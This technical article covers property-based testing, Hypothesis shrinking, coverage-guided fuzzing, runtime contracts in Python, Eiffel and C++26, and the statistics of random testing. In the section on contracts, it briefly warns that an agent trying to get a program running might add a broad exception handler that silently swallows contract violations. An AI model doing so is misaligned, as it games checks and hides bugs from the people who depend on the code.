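The search ends at [0, 0] because no shorter list fails and 0 is the simplest integer. A programmer who sees that `quicksort([0, 0])` returns [0] can easily tell that the function drops duplicates.

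After the third step, the list is [−4, −4]. MacIver (2019), in a blog post on test-case reduction, calls such a list one-minimal because removing any single element makes the failure disappear. Delta debugging, an older method for simplifying failing inputs, aims for a one-minimal result. A reducer that only deletes elements would stop at [−4, −4], and so would one that changes a single number at a time, because changing either number alone makes the pair unequal. To reach [0, 0], a reducer has to change both numbers together, which Hypothesis does by trying the same change on equal values.

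The original QuickCheck reported counterexamples without simplifying them. Claessen and Hughes describe shrinking as an extension by one of their users, Andy Gill, who added a function called `smaller` that returns simpler versions of a value. Later versions of QuickCheck made shrinking standard. Each type needs its own shrinking function, which may not preserve the precondition. If a test of `insert` fails on the sorted list [2, 5, 9], a shrinker for ordinary lists could propose [2, 0, 9]. A test that relies on its generator to supply sorted lists would not reject this list. `insert` may well fail on it, and QuickCheck would then report a false alarm instead of the real bug it had found.

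### How Hypothesis shrinks the random choices

Hypothesis avoids this problem by recording the generator's random choices, editing those instead of the list, and running the generator again (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*). Any resulting input is therefore one the generator could have produced originally. With the third generator above, [2, 5, 9] might come from a starting value of 2 and gaps of 0, 3 and 4. Lowering the gap of 3 to 0 gives [2, 2, 6], which is still sorted.

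Their worked example is a program that crashes on unbalanced trees. The generator reads one bit at a time, where 1 means a branch with two subtrees and 0 means a leaf. The first failing tree came from 25 bits:

> 1101101100001101101001000 → 101101101001000 → 1011000 → 1010100

The first two steps replace the bits of a whole subtree with a single 0, which turns the subtree into a leaf. The last step swaps two bits, which swaps two subtrees. The only information the reducer has about the trees is a record of which bits each part of the generator used.

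Hypothesis prefers shorter sequences. If two sequences have the same length, it prefers the one with the lower value at the first position where they differ. This is called shortlex order. Shorter sequences usually give smaller inputs, though not always. For C programs from the generator Csmith, the correlation between sequence length and program size was 0.73.

The design of a generator affects how well this works. Hypothesis's list generator makes a choice before each element about whether to continue. In a simplified notation with whole numbers instead of bits, [7, −4, 12, −4] becomes

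> 1, 7, 1, −4, 1, 12, 1, −4, 0

where each 1 means "another element" and the final 0 means "stop". Deleting the adjacent pair 1, 7 removes the 7 from the list. If the generator drew the length first, the sequence would be 4, 7, −4, 12, −4, and the reducer would have to delete the 7 and lower the 4 at the same time. For a list of n elements, finding such pairs of changes can take on the order of n² attempts.

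MacIver and Donaldson compared Hypothesis with C-Reduce, a specialized reducer for C programs, and Picire, an implementation of delta debugging. They used 200 failing programs in each language and measured the average size in bytes after formatting:

| | C programs | Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reduction | 1,964 | 417 |
| C-Reduce | 120 | 71 |
| Picire | 345 | 76 |
| Hypothesis | 812 | 72 |

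Hypothesis matched the others on Python but did much worse on C, partly because Csmith adds the same standard code to every program, so the smallest it can generate is about 410 bytes. The other tools could delete that code, but they could also introduce undefined behaviour, for which the C standard sets no requirements. For many of the bugs, they needed extra checks to reject programs with undefined behaviour.

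Keles and colleagues report a much worse result for this approach. They compared RackCheck, which also shrinks the random choices, with a simple shrinker that edits the input directly, on 360 failing terms from a small typed language. The direct shrinker made the terms 2.66 times smaller on average, and RackCheck only 1.04 times. RackCheck produced a smaller term in 66 cases and a larger one in 68. This is weak evidence about Hypothesis itself, whose reducer had 15 kinds of transformation by 2020, many of them added after users reported poor results. But it does show that shrinking the choices doesn't guarantee small inputs, even though it guarantees valid ones.

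The reducer works on choices, so it doesn't depend on the language that uses them. In 2026 Antithesis, a software-testing company that MacIver joined, released Hegel, a library that runs Hypothesis behind the scenes to supply random data to tests in Rust. Support for other languages is planned.

### What happens after a failure

Hypothesis saves each failing input in a local database and tries it first on the next run. A bug that took thousands of draws to find therefore shows up again immediately, and a programmer can check a fix without repeating the search. According to the Hypothesis documentation, programmers shouldn't rely on this database, because upgrading the library or editing the test can invalidate the saved inputs. To keep an input permanently, the programmer adds it above the test, for instance as `@example([0, 0])`, and Hypothesis tries it on every run.

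Hypothesis runs the final counterexample again before reporting it. If the test now passes, something other than the input, such as a global variable or the time of day, affected the outcome, and Hypothesis reports the test as flaky.

Hypothesis uses different defaults on continuous integration servers, the machines that run a project's tests after each change. It turns the database off and derives its random seed from the test function, so every run draws the same inputs until someone changes the test, Python or Hypothesis. This makes failures easy to reproduce, but repeated runs without such a change test no new inputs.

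### Testing sequences of calls

Some bugs appear only after several calls. Suppose a search tree's `delete` marks a node as removed, and `insert` forgets to clear the mark when the same key comes back. No single call on a new tree reveals this. For such cases Hypothesis can generate the calls as well as their arguments. The programmer lists the possible operations as rules and states what must hold between them:

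```python
class TreeTest(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.tree, self.model = Tree(), {}

    @rule(k=st.integers(0, 9), v=st.integers())
    def insert(self, k, v):
        self.tree.insert(k, v)
        self.model[k] = v

    @rule(k=st.integers(0, 9))
    def delete(self, k):
        self.tree.delete(k)
        self.model.pop(k, None)

    @invariant()
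    def same_contents(self):
        assert self.tree.items() == sorted(self.model.items())
```

The dictionary is a model of the tree, as in Hughes's tests, and the keys come from a small range, so several calls are likely to use the same one. By default, Hypothesis makes at most 50 calls per run, so 100 runs can make 5,000. It picks each rule with another random choice, so the same reducer can drop calls from the sequence. Here it could reduce the sequence to three calls that insert key 0, delete it and insert it again.

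### Letting earlier runs guide later ones

The basic loop draws each input without using the results of earlier runs. This makes it poor at finding bugs that require several unlikely conditions. Suppose a function crashes only if its input begins with four particular bytes, and that it checks them one at a time. A random input has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of causing the crash, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided tool records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input passes the first check, the tool keeps it and tries variations of it. If each variation changes only the next byte, the tool needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total.

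HypoFuzz does this for existing Hypothesis tests. *Announcing HypoFuzz* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2021) describes it as also dividing its time among all the tests in a project to find bugs as fast as possible. Hypothesis published a fuller introduction in November 2025. The documentation recommends HypoFuzz for tests that would otherwise run more than 100,000 times, and says it works best when it can run for minutes or hours.

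Coverage helps only if getting closer to the bug makes new code run. If the function compared all four bytes in one step, a partly correct input would run the same code as an entirely wrong one. Coverage doesn't help with the faulty quicksort either. No line handles repeated elements, so a list with a repeat runs the same lines as a list without one.

A programmer can also supply the signal directly by passing a number, such as the rounding error of a calculation, to Hypothesis's `target()` function. The search then favours inputs that make that number larger. According to the Hypothesis documentation, the effect becomes noticeable above about 1,000 runs, ten times the default.

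### Writing a different loop

Each of these strategies changes the loop, and most libraries do not let their users do that. In QuickCheck a property is essentially a function, and code outside the library can run it but cannot take it apart to find the generator or the condition. Keles and colleagues point out that adding coverage guidance has therefore required a new library or a major redesign of an old one. Their alternative is to store the property as data. In Python notation, the test of `insert` might look like this:

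```python
[ForAll("x", integers),
 ForAll("xs", lists_of_integers),
 Implies(lambda env: env["xs"] == sorted(env["xs"])),
 Check(lambda env: is_sorted_copy([env["x"]] + env["xs"],
                                  insert(env["x"], env["xs"])))]
```

Here `env` holds the values drawn so far. An ordinary function can go through this list, draw a value at each `ForAll`, discard the test if the condition at an `Implies` fails, and evaluate the property at `Check`. Another function can go through the same list but mutate old values instead of drawing new ones. Keles and colleagues built versions for Racket and for the proof assistant Rocq, and found that they were not notably slower than existing libraries.

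They used this freedom to test how a coverage-guided loop should choose which earlier input to vary next. They compared 21 configurations on 65 tasks, each with a planted bug and a property that could detect it, and made five attempts per task. For 34 of the tasks, no configuration found the bug within a minute. On the other 31, only the configurations that always picked the most promising input found bugs in all five attempts. FuzzChick, an earlier coverage-guided tool for Rocq, took inputs in the order they arrived.

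A parallel loop gave more mixed results. With four threads, it was about three times as fast on the ten tasks where the times differed by more than a tenth of a second. Across all 49 tasks where the times differed by more than a millisecond, it took 20% longer on average, because most of the bugs were so easy to find that starting the threads took more time than running in parallel saved.

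## Runtime contracts that check each call as the program runs

A runtime contract checks the calls that other code makes to a function, in tests or in production, rather than generating inputs as QuickCheck and Hypothesis do. Because a contract can also include preconditions, the programmer can tell from a failure whether to look for the bug in the function or in its caller.

### Conditions before and after the call

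The contract on `quicksort` in the first section had only a postcondition. This fuller version, again written with icontract, belongs to a function that passes its list on to `quicksort`:

```python
@icontract.require(lambda xs: all(isinstance(x, int) for x in xs))
@icontract.snapshot(lambda xs: xs[:])
@icontract.ensure(lambda OLD, result: is_sorted_copy(OLD.xs, result))
def sort_integers(xs):
    return quicksort(xs)
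```

The `require` line is the precondition, which icontract evaluates before the call. The `snapshot` line copies the list before the function can change it, and the `ensure` line compares the result with that copy. The earlier contract had no copy, so it compared the result with `xs` as it stood after the call. This function would have satisfied it:

```python
def quicksort(xs):
    xs.clear()
    return xs
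```

The function empties the caller's list and returns it. Both arguments of `is_sorted_copy` are then empty, so the check passes without a snapshot. The property-based test in the first section misses this bug for the same reason. With the snapshot, the contract fails on every non-empty list. The copy `xs[:]` is enough for integers, but it copies only the list, not the objects in it. If the list held customer records and the function altered one of them, the altered record would appear in the copy too.

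A class invariant is a condition that every object of a class must satisfy, such as the key order in a search tree. icontract checks invariants after an object's creation and before and after each call to a public method. A method may break an invariant while it runs, as long as the invariant holds again before the method returns. By default, icontract doesn't check invariants when other code assigns to an attribute directly. Version 2.7.0 added this check as an option for people who accept slower programs, according to icontract's *CHANGELOG*.

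Invariants that involve two objects can cause false alarms. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) describes a tree in which each node must be the left or right child of its parent. To remove a left child, the parent clears its link to the child, then calls a method on the child to clear the link back. The child's invariant is false when that call starts, although the call is about to repair it. The paper's solution is to mark an object as open while one of its public methods runs. A programmer can then declare that the child's invariant depends on its parent, and the checker skips that invariant while the parent is open.

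### Meyer's rule of blame

Bertrand Meyer made contracts a central part of the Eiffel programming language and called the approach Design by Contract. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) compares a function call to hiring a courier. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation is the other side's benefit, and the courier has no obligation if the parcel is too heavy.

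A failed precondition means that the caller has a bug, as when someone calls `sort_integers(["b", "a"])`. A failed postcondition means that the function or something it calls has a bug, as when `sort_integers([2, 1, 2])` returns `[1, 2]`.

Meyer used this division to argue against defensive programming, the practice of checking every condition wherever it might fail. Redundant checks make a program longer, and the extra code can have bugs. Meyer's rule is that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` statement in the body, never in both. A caller doesn't have to test the precondition either if earlier code already ensures it. For example, code that sorts a list and then runs a binary search on it can rely on the sort's postcondition, which implies that the list is in order.

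This works only if the caller's reasoning is correct, and Meyer gives a case where that reasoning can fail. A program checks that a queue has room, but another processor fills the queue before the program adds its item. The call then violates the precondition even though the caller tested it.

Subclasses need a further rule, because code written for the parent class may end up calling the subclass's version of a method. A subclass may accept more inputs than its parent or guarantee more about the result, but it may not accept fewer inputs or guarantee less. Eiffel and icontract enforce this by joining the old and new preconditions with "or" and the postconditions with "and". In one icontract example, the parent requires an even number and the child requires a multiple of 3, so the child accepts both 2 and 3 but rejects 5. Adding a stricter precondition in a subclass therefore has no effect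 on which inputs it accepts.

### Functions passed as arguments

The rule of blame becomes harder to apply when one function receives another as an argument. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, use the example of a function g with this contract:

> (integer above 9 → integer from 0 to 99) → integer from 0 to 99

The part in parentheses describes the function f that g receives. Nobody can check f when the call to g begins, because that would mean trying every integer above 9. Findler and Felleisen's solution is to wait until something calls f, and then to check that one argument and that one result. In Python, the checker could replace f with a wrapper like this:

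```python
def guard(f, valid_input, valid_output, supplier, user):
    def checked(x):
        if not valid_input(x):
            raise ContractError(blame=user)
        y = f(x)
        if not valid_output(y):
            raise ContractError(blame=supplier)
        return y
    return checked
```

Here `supplier` is the code that passed f to g, and `user` is g. If g calls f with 0, g is at fault, because it must call f only with numbers above 9. If g calls f with 10 and gets −10 back, whoever supplied f is at fault. Findler and Felleisen generalize this rule: g is responsible for a condition that is to the left of an even number of arrows, and g's caller is responsible if the number is odd.

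| Condition | Arrows to its right that contain it on their left side | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The number g passes to f is above 9 | 2 | g |
| The number f returns is from 0 to 99 | 1 | g's caller |
| The number g returns is from 0 to 99 | 0 | g |

The failure can come long after the call that caused it. In one of their examples, `save` stores whatever function it receives, and `use` calls the stored function later. A faulty function passes through `save` without an error and fails only in `use`, so the wrapper has to record where the function came from. *Does blame shifting work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) describes the practical purpose of this as narrowing down the code that a programmer has to examine.

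### How contracts differ from similar checks

Input validation handles mistakes that a correct program should expect. If someone types "ten" into a field for numbers, the program has no bug and should ask again. Meyer leaves such cases to ordinary `if` statements rather than contracts. A team may turn contracts off, but the program still needs validation.

A type check restricts what kind of value a function accepts or returns. The type "list of integers" fits every output of the faulty quicksort. Some type systems are more expressive, but Findler and Felleisen argue that programmers want to state many conditions that existing type systems cannot express.

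An `assert` statement can contain the same condition as a contract, but it runs only where the programmer puts it. `quicksort` has two `return` statements, so an `assert` just before the last one never runs for the empty list. A contract surrounds the whole call, so it checks the result from either `return`. It is also part of the function's interface. Eiffel's `short` command removes each function's body and prints the rest, including the contract, as documentation. A plain `assert` also doesn't record whether the caller or the function is to blame.

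### What checking costs

The contract on `sort_integers` goes through the list several times. For n elements it takes about n steps to check the types, n to copy the list, n − 1 to check the order, 2n to count the values in both lists and n to compare the counts. That is 6n − 1 steps. The `quicksort` in the example compares each element with the pivot twice, once for each group. For a list in random order without repeats, it makes an average of

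> 4(n + 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) − 8n

comparisons. Counting every step equally gives a rough idea of the relative cost:

| Elements | Comparisons to sort | Steps to check | Check relative to sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 59 | 121% |
| 1,000 | 21,972 | 5,999 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 49.6 million | 6.0 million | 12% |

Checking takes less time relative to sorting as the list grows, because sorting time grows faster than the length of the list. This holds only if the contract checks just the outermost call. If the contract were attached to `quicksort` itself and ran for every recursive call, a call with m elements would need 6m − 1 steps of checking in addition to its own 2(m − 1) comparisons. Checking would then take at least three times as many steps as sorting for a list of any length.

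For other functions, even a single check can take far longer than the function itself. Binary search finds an element in a sorted list of a million with about 20 comparisons, but checking the precondition that the list is sorted takes 999,999. Contracts like this can be marked with icontract's `SLOW` flag so that they run only during development. A faster check can sometimes stay on in production. For sorting, `len(result) == len(OLD.xs)` takes almost no time once the snapshot exists and catches the faulty quicksort, although it misses many other bugs.

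Each contract also has a fixed cost that doesn't depend on its condition. icontract's *Benchmarks* give these times per call for a simple postcondition:

| Method | Microseconds per call |
|---|---|
| Check written directly in the function | 0.15 |
| deal (`ensure`) | 1.04 |
| icontract | 4.39 |
| dpcontracts | 52.51 |

deal and dpcontracts are two other Python contract libraries. At these rates, a million calls with an icontract postcondition take an extra 4.4 seconds, which matters for a tiny function in an inner loop and hardly at all for one that reads a file. The measurements used Python 3.9 and icontract 2.6.1, and the library has since reached version 2.7.3.

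### Checks that change the program or do nothing

A contract shouldn't affect a correct program, but a condition is ordinary code and can have side effects. This function adds up numbers that must not be negative:

```python
@icontract.require(lambda numbers: all(n >= 0 for n in numbers))
def total(numbers):
    return sum(numbers)
```

`total([1, 2, 3])` returns 6, but `total(iter([1, 2, 3]))` returns 0 because an iterator supplies its values only once and the precondition has already used them. With contracts off, the second call also returns 6. Meyer warned that any function used in a condition must leave the program's state unchanged. A side effect can also hide a bug, as when one of Polikarpova and colleagues' checks accidentally repaired the invalid object it was supposed to report. After a violation, icontract runs the condition again to find the values for its error message, which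 can repeat any side effects.

Running Python with the `-O` option disables plain `assert` statements and, unless a programmer has overridden the default, contracts in both icontract and deal. This is a sensible way to save time if the contracts are only there to find bugs, but it is dangerous if someone has used them for validation. icontract allows a contract to raise a custom error such as `ValueError`, which callers may come to rely on to reject bad input, and `-O` removes that protection. Deal's *Runtime* documentation describes a warning for programs that disable contracts during tests or enable them in production. It also notes that disabled contracts still slow each call slightly unless the program disables them permanently before it defines the functions.

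A contract can also be active and have no effect, because other code catches the error:

```python
try:
    rows = sort_integers(rows)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If the postcondition fails, this program continues with the unsorted rows. icontract's error is a kind of `AssertionError`, so any handler this broad will catch it, even an older one written for network failures. Deal's documentation advises against catching violations in general, since each one means the program has a bug. An agent that has to get a program running could quickly add such a handler.

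### Contracts in C++26

Eiffel has had contracts from the start, whereas Python programmers need a library. C++ is adding them to the language itself in its 2026 standard, C++26. A programmer can write preconditions and postconditions on a function's declaration, and `contract_assert` inside its body:

```cpp
std::vector<int> quicksort(const std::vector<int>& xs)
    post (ys: std::ranges::is_sorted(ys))
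    post (ys: ys.size() == xs.size());
```

The feature is deliberately small. It has no class invariants and no notation for old values. It does define four modes for handling a condition, which the standard calls evaluation semantics:

| Mode | Evaluates the condition | After a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | (Not applicable) |
| Observe | Yes | Calls a violation handler, then continues |
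| Enforce | Yes | Calls the handler, then ends the program |
| Quick-enforce | Yes | Ends the program immediately |

The observe setting is useful for adding contracts to an old program, because the handler can log violations without stopping a service that people depend on. It can also be dangerous: if the violated condition was that an index lies inside an array, the program goes on to read outside the array.

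Some objections arise because compiler settings usually determine the mode, so the same source code may check a condition in one build and ignore it in another. Large C++ programs also combine separately compiled files. If two files contain the same inline function but only one was compiled with checks, the linker may keep only the unchecked copy, and a programmer who turned the checks on would not get them. Supporters can answer that a mode fixed in the source would make contracts unusable for anyone who needs checks in testing and full speed in production.

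The committee added contracts to the draft in February 2025 by 100 votes to 14, with 12 abstentions. Neațu (2026), in *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, pointed out that several proposals to fix perceived problems had not reached consensus, and suggested reconsidering whether contracts belonged in C++26. Three weeks later the committee finished its technical work on C++26 with contracts included. According to Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done!*, the final vote was 114 to 12 with 3 abstentions, and the opposition was mainly about contracts. By then, the development version of the GCC compiler already supported contracts. In August 2026, someone on the committee's Std-Proposals (2026) mailing list asked whether the committee could still reconsider. The reply was that national standards bodies already seemed to be voting on the draft, and that reconsidering would require a number of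 countries to vote down C++26 as a whole.

### A contract as a property-based test

Since `sort_integers` checks its own result, a property-based test only has to call it:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort_integers(xs):
    sort_integers(xs)
```

This looks like a test that only checks for crashes, but here the function raises an error whenever its result is wrong.

The precondition can replace part of the generator. The add-on icontract-hypothesis, which connects icontract and Hypothesis, can infer a generator from it. In an example from its documentation, a function has the precondition x > 0 and a postcondition that the result is positive, but it returns x − 1000. The tool draws positive numbers and reports that x = 1 gives −999. The `cases` function in deal works similarly and draws 50 inputs by default. A precondition such as `xs == sorted(xs)` is less helpful,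 because a tool that can only filter will again discard most of the longer lists.

A testing tool has to apply the rule of blame to preconditions. Suppose it tests a function `report`, which calls `sort_integers`. If the tool generates an input that violates the precondition of `report`, it should discard that input. If `report` receives a valid input but passes strings to `sort_integers`, the precondition of `sort_integers` fails because `report` has a bug. A tool that discarded every test with a failed precondition would miss this bug.

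Contracts also need to restrict when a function may raise an exception. Deal's *Tests* page develops a contract for `index_of`, a function that finds the first position of an item in a list. The postconditions require that the position is inside the list, that the item is there and that it occurs nowhere earlier. If the item is absent, the function may raise a `LookupError`. A function that always raises this error would satisfy all three postconditions, since it never returns a result to check. The example therefore also requires that the error occurs only if the item is absent.

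Contracts are poorly suited to properties that compare several runs. To state that sorting `xs + xs` doubles the length of the result, the postcondition of `quicksort` would have to call `quicksort`, which would check its postcondition again, and the recursion would never end unless the library stopped it. Round trips and metamorphic relations are easier to write as separate tests. Static tools can also take runtime contracts as input, as CrossHair's *Kinds of Contracts* describes for icontract and deal.

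### What people write and what stronger contracts find

In practice, few contracts look like `is_sorted_copy`. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) studied 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java over more than 7,700 revisions. In two thirds of the projects, at least a third of the functions had a precondition or a postcondition on average. Most of the conditions were very simple. In the C# projects, 80–96% of the preconditions included a check that a reference was not null, as did 34–92% of the postconditions in all but one project, which had none. Preconditions and postconditions hardly ever constrained every element of a collection, as "each element is at most the next" does.

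The count may understate such conditions, because a programmer can put the loop in a separate function and call it from the contract, as Meyer recommends. The selection of projects has the opposite effect, since Estler and colleagues looked only for projects that used contracts, and typical software has far fewer contracts. Of 44 Java projects that officially used them, only 6 had enough contracts and revisions to qualify.

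The study found that contracts stay consistent with the code. Programmers changed a function's body much more often than its contract, and an outdated contract soon causes an error because contracts run during testing. When programmers changed contracts, they added conditions more often than they removed them, although the evidence for this is weaker.

Polikarpova and colleagues measured what a team gains by writing more than null checks. They took 21 classes from EiffelBase, Eiffel's standard library of data structures, and replaced the postconditions and invariants with much stronger ones. The code stayed the same. A random testing tool then ran both versions for a total of 1,680 hours:

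| | Original contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults found | 48 | 103 |
| Found only with this version | 7 | 62 |
| Faults caused by a wrong contract | 15 | 0 |
| Contract size relative to code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct faults as bugs to fix. One was in a function that merges one list into another at a cursor. If the cursor is before the first element, merging "un" into "fold" should give "unfold", but the function returned "funold". The original postcondition checked only the length of the merged list and the position of the cursor, which were both correct. The strong postcondition specified the whole sequence of elements, in the same way as the permutation check for sorting.

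Strong contracts also identified the faulty method more accurately. In one set class, the method `replace` could introduce a duplicate. The original invariant allowed duplicates, so the failure appeared later in `remove`, which deleted only one of the two copies. With an invariant that forbids duplicates, the failure appeared in `replace`. The original version had 12 faults that were misleading in this way, and the strong version had one.

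Writing the strong contracts took one person about five weeks, which works out at roughly four faults found per working day. Data structures are a favourable case because a list or a set, unlike a billing system, has an obvious mathematical description. The experiment also provides little evidence about speed in production. Both versions ran a similar number of tests per hour, but Polikarpova and colleagues suspect this is because random tests mostly use small structures.

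A language model could reduce the work of writing contracts, but contracts that it derives from the code could describe a bug as if it were intended, just as QuickSpec's equations can.

### Real inputs, but only after the call

Suppose a function gives a wrong result for one real input in a million. A default run of 100 generated inputs would have about a 0.01% chance of including such an input, even if the generator matched real use perfectly. A service that handles ten million calls a day would encounter about ten such inputs daily, and a contract would report each failure with its input. Nobody would think to generate some of these inputs, such as a customer file that has been through six years of software upgrades.

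The drawback is that a postcondition runs after the function has done its work. For a pure function like `sort_integers`, this is early enough to stop a wrong list from reaching the rest of the program. If the function sends a payment, the postcondition can detect a wrong amount but can't reverse the payment. Preconditions are safer in this respect because they run before the function does anything. Eiffel's default setting, as Meyer describes it, checks only preconditions, on the reasoning that a published library has probably had most of its bugs removed, while the new code that calls it has not.

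Even in the best case, a failed check gives an error to someone who was waiting for a result. Whether an error is better than a wrong answer depends on the program, but the largest deployment described by Sutter suggests that it often is. Google turned on checks in its C++ standard library, mostly preconditions such as "this index is inside the array", across hundreds of millions of lines of code. The checks slowed programs by 0.3% on average and led to fixes for more than 1,000 bugs, and the rate of crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30%. Only five services opted out entirely because of reliability or performance. However, these conditions are among the fastest to check, and a check that reads a whole list after every call would be much harder to leave on.

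## What random testing misses

Passing a property-based test on 100 random inputs shows that a function is probably correct only if the generator produces bug-exposing inputs reasonably often, the draws are independent, and the property is false whenever the function goes wrong. If "correct" means that users will not run into the bug, the generated inputs must also resemble real use.

### What 100 passes rule out

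Let p be the probability that one draw from the generator is a counterexample. If the draws are independent, the probability that n of them all miss the bug is

> (1 − p)ⁿ

| p | Chance that 100 draws find the bug | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 3% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 2³² | 0.000002% | 12.9 billion |

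The last row describes a bug that only one 32-bit value triggers, with a generator that draws all such values equally often.

The same formula gives an upper bound on p when all n inputs pass. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 2.95% after 100 passing inputs and 0.03% after 10,000. If p were above the bound, the test would pass less than 5% of the time.

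The chance that a function is correct after passing the test also depends on how common bugs were to begin with, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Suppose a team tests 1,000 functions, of which 500 are correct and 500 have a bug that each random input has a probability p = 1% of triggering. All the correct functions pass 100 random inputs, but so do about 183 of the faulty ones, so 73% of the functions that pass are correct. If p = 0.1%, only 53% are correct, barely more than the 50% before testing. If p = 10%, nearly every function that passes is correct.

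The argument therefore works well for bugs with a large p. Many bugs are like this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) reports that 76% of the mutants its tests caught were caught within the first 20 inputs. A test that has passed 100 times has probably ruled out most of the easy bugs, but it gives little information about the others.

The bound also requires independent draws, but Hypothesis sometimes reuses parts of earlier inputs. This usually helps, but it makes the bound approximate. A more serious problem is that Hypothesis reuses its random seed on continuous integration servers, so fifty successful runs of an unchanged test there repeat the same 100 draws, and the bound stays at 3% instead of falling to 0.06%.

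### How the generator changes the odds for quicksort

For the faulty quicksort, p is the probability that a list contains a repeated element. If the generator draws ten elements uniformly from N integers, this is

> p = 1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − 9/N)

For large N, p is close to 45/N, because ten elements form 45 pairs and each pair matches with probability 1/N.

| Possible integers | Lists with a repeat | Chance that 100 lists reveal the bug |
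|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 37% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.45% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0045% | 0.45% |

The function and the property are the same in every row. With 10,000 possible integers, the test passes 64% of the time, and it would take 666 lists to reach a 95% chance of finding the bug. With ten possible integers, the first list almost always reveals the bug, but a test with that narrow a range could never find a bug that affects only negative numbers or numbers above a million.

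Hypothesis does better than this table suggests because it doesn't draw uniformly. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* says that its distribution is meant to find failures in as few runs as possible, not to be uniform or realistic. For integers, it mixes numbers of different bit widths, which makes repeats more likely. If a generator picks a width of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits with equal probability and then a number of that width, two elements have a 1 in 16 chance of both being 8-bit, and two 8-bit numbers have a 1 in 256 chance of matching. About 1.1% of ten-element lists then contain a repeat, and 100 lists have a 67% chance of revealing the bug. With uniform 64-bit integers, the chance would be practically zero. Hypothesis' real distribution is more complicated, and it also copies parts of an input, which makes repeats even more likely.

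### p describes the generator, not the users

Suppose a shop uses the faulty quicksort to sort the ages of 200 customers. There are fewer than 130 possible ages, so every list has a repeat and every call returns a wrong result. The test with 10,000 integers would still pass 64% of the time. Conversely, a generator that favours extreme values may quickly find a bug triggered by the largest 64-bit integer, which no customer will enter.

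Fuzzers are tools that feed a program large numbers of random inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that how often a fuzzer hits a bug depends on its input generator, not on how people use the software. The same is true of the 3/n bound. If at most 3% of drawn lists fail, it doesn't follow that at most 3% of calls in production will fail, unless the generator draws each kind of input about as often as users supply it. Hypothesis deliberately doesn't, because a realistic distribution would waste most of its draws on ordinary inputs.

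### Seven blind spots

Random testing would find a bug with a small but nonzero p given enough draws, but some bugs have p = 0, for which the formula gives a miss probability of 1 for every n.

| Cause | Example | Would more draws help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare values | One 32-bit number triggers the bug | Yes, but it takes billions |
| Relations between inputs | Two keys have to be equal | Yes, unless the relation is very unlikely |
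| Long call sequences | A stack fails once it holds more than 40 items | Rarely |
| Size limits | The bug needs 1,000 elements and the generator stops at 50 | No |
| Discards | A filter rejects nearly all large trees | Yes, but slowly; not if the filter removes the failures themselves |
| Symmetric inputs | `reverse` does nothing, and every drawn list is a palindrome | No |
| Hidden behaviour | The output looks the same with and without the bug | No |

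**Rare values.** At 1,000 tests per second, 12.9 billion draws would take about five months. If the value appears in the source code, as in `if x == 1234567890`, Hypothesis can find it much sooner by trying that constant. This doesn't work if the code checks a value calculated from the input. For example, if a function fails only when the 32-bit checksum of its input is 0, the code contains the 0 but not an input that produces it.

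Random testing can miss bugs that depend on a relation between inputs. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that compares generators by how quickly they find planted bugs. One experiment used search trees of 3 to 30 nodes and drew the keys for a tree with n nodes from 1 to 2n. One bug appeared only if two keys were equal and their values differed. If both keys are drawn independently from that range, they match with probability 1/(2n), which is 1/6 for the smallest trees and 1/60 for the largest.

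Another bug made `delete` work only on the key at the root. The property deleted two keys in both orders and compared the results, so it could fail only if one key was the root and the other became the root afterwards. Under the same assumption, the probability of this is about 1/(2n²), or 1 in 18 for 3 nodes and 1 in 1,800 for 30. This bug had the steepest increase in the number of tests needed.

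In this experiment small trees were generally enough, and large ones were sometimes much worse, although testers often assume that large inputs are better because they exercise more behaviour at once. Keles and colleagues recommend properties with fewer inputs, or generators that take the relation between inputs into account. For instance, a generator that reuses the first key half the time makes the keys match in at least half of all tests, whatever the size of the tree.

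A relation can also hold between the elements of one input. MacIver (2015), in *On the new data generation in hypothesis*, asks how a generator could produce a list of more than 100 numbers that all have the same sign. If each of 100 signs is an independent coin toss, the probability is 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Longer lists or larger numbers don't help. One solution is to draw a probability q for each list, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then make each element positive with probability q. The chance that all 100 signs agree becomes

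> ∫₀¹ (q¹⁰⁰ + (1 − q)¹⁰⁰) dq = 2/101

which is about 2%. A hundred such lists have an 86% chance of including at least one with a single sign. No individual element has become more likely to be positive, since the average of q is still one half.

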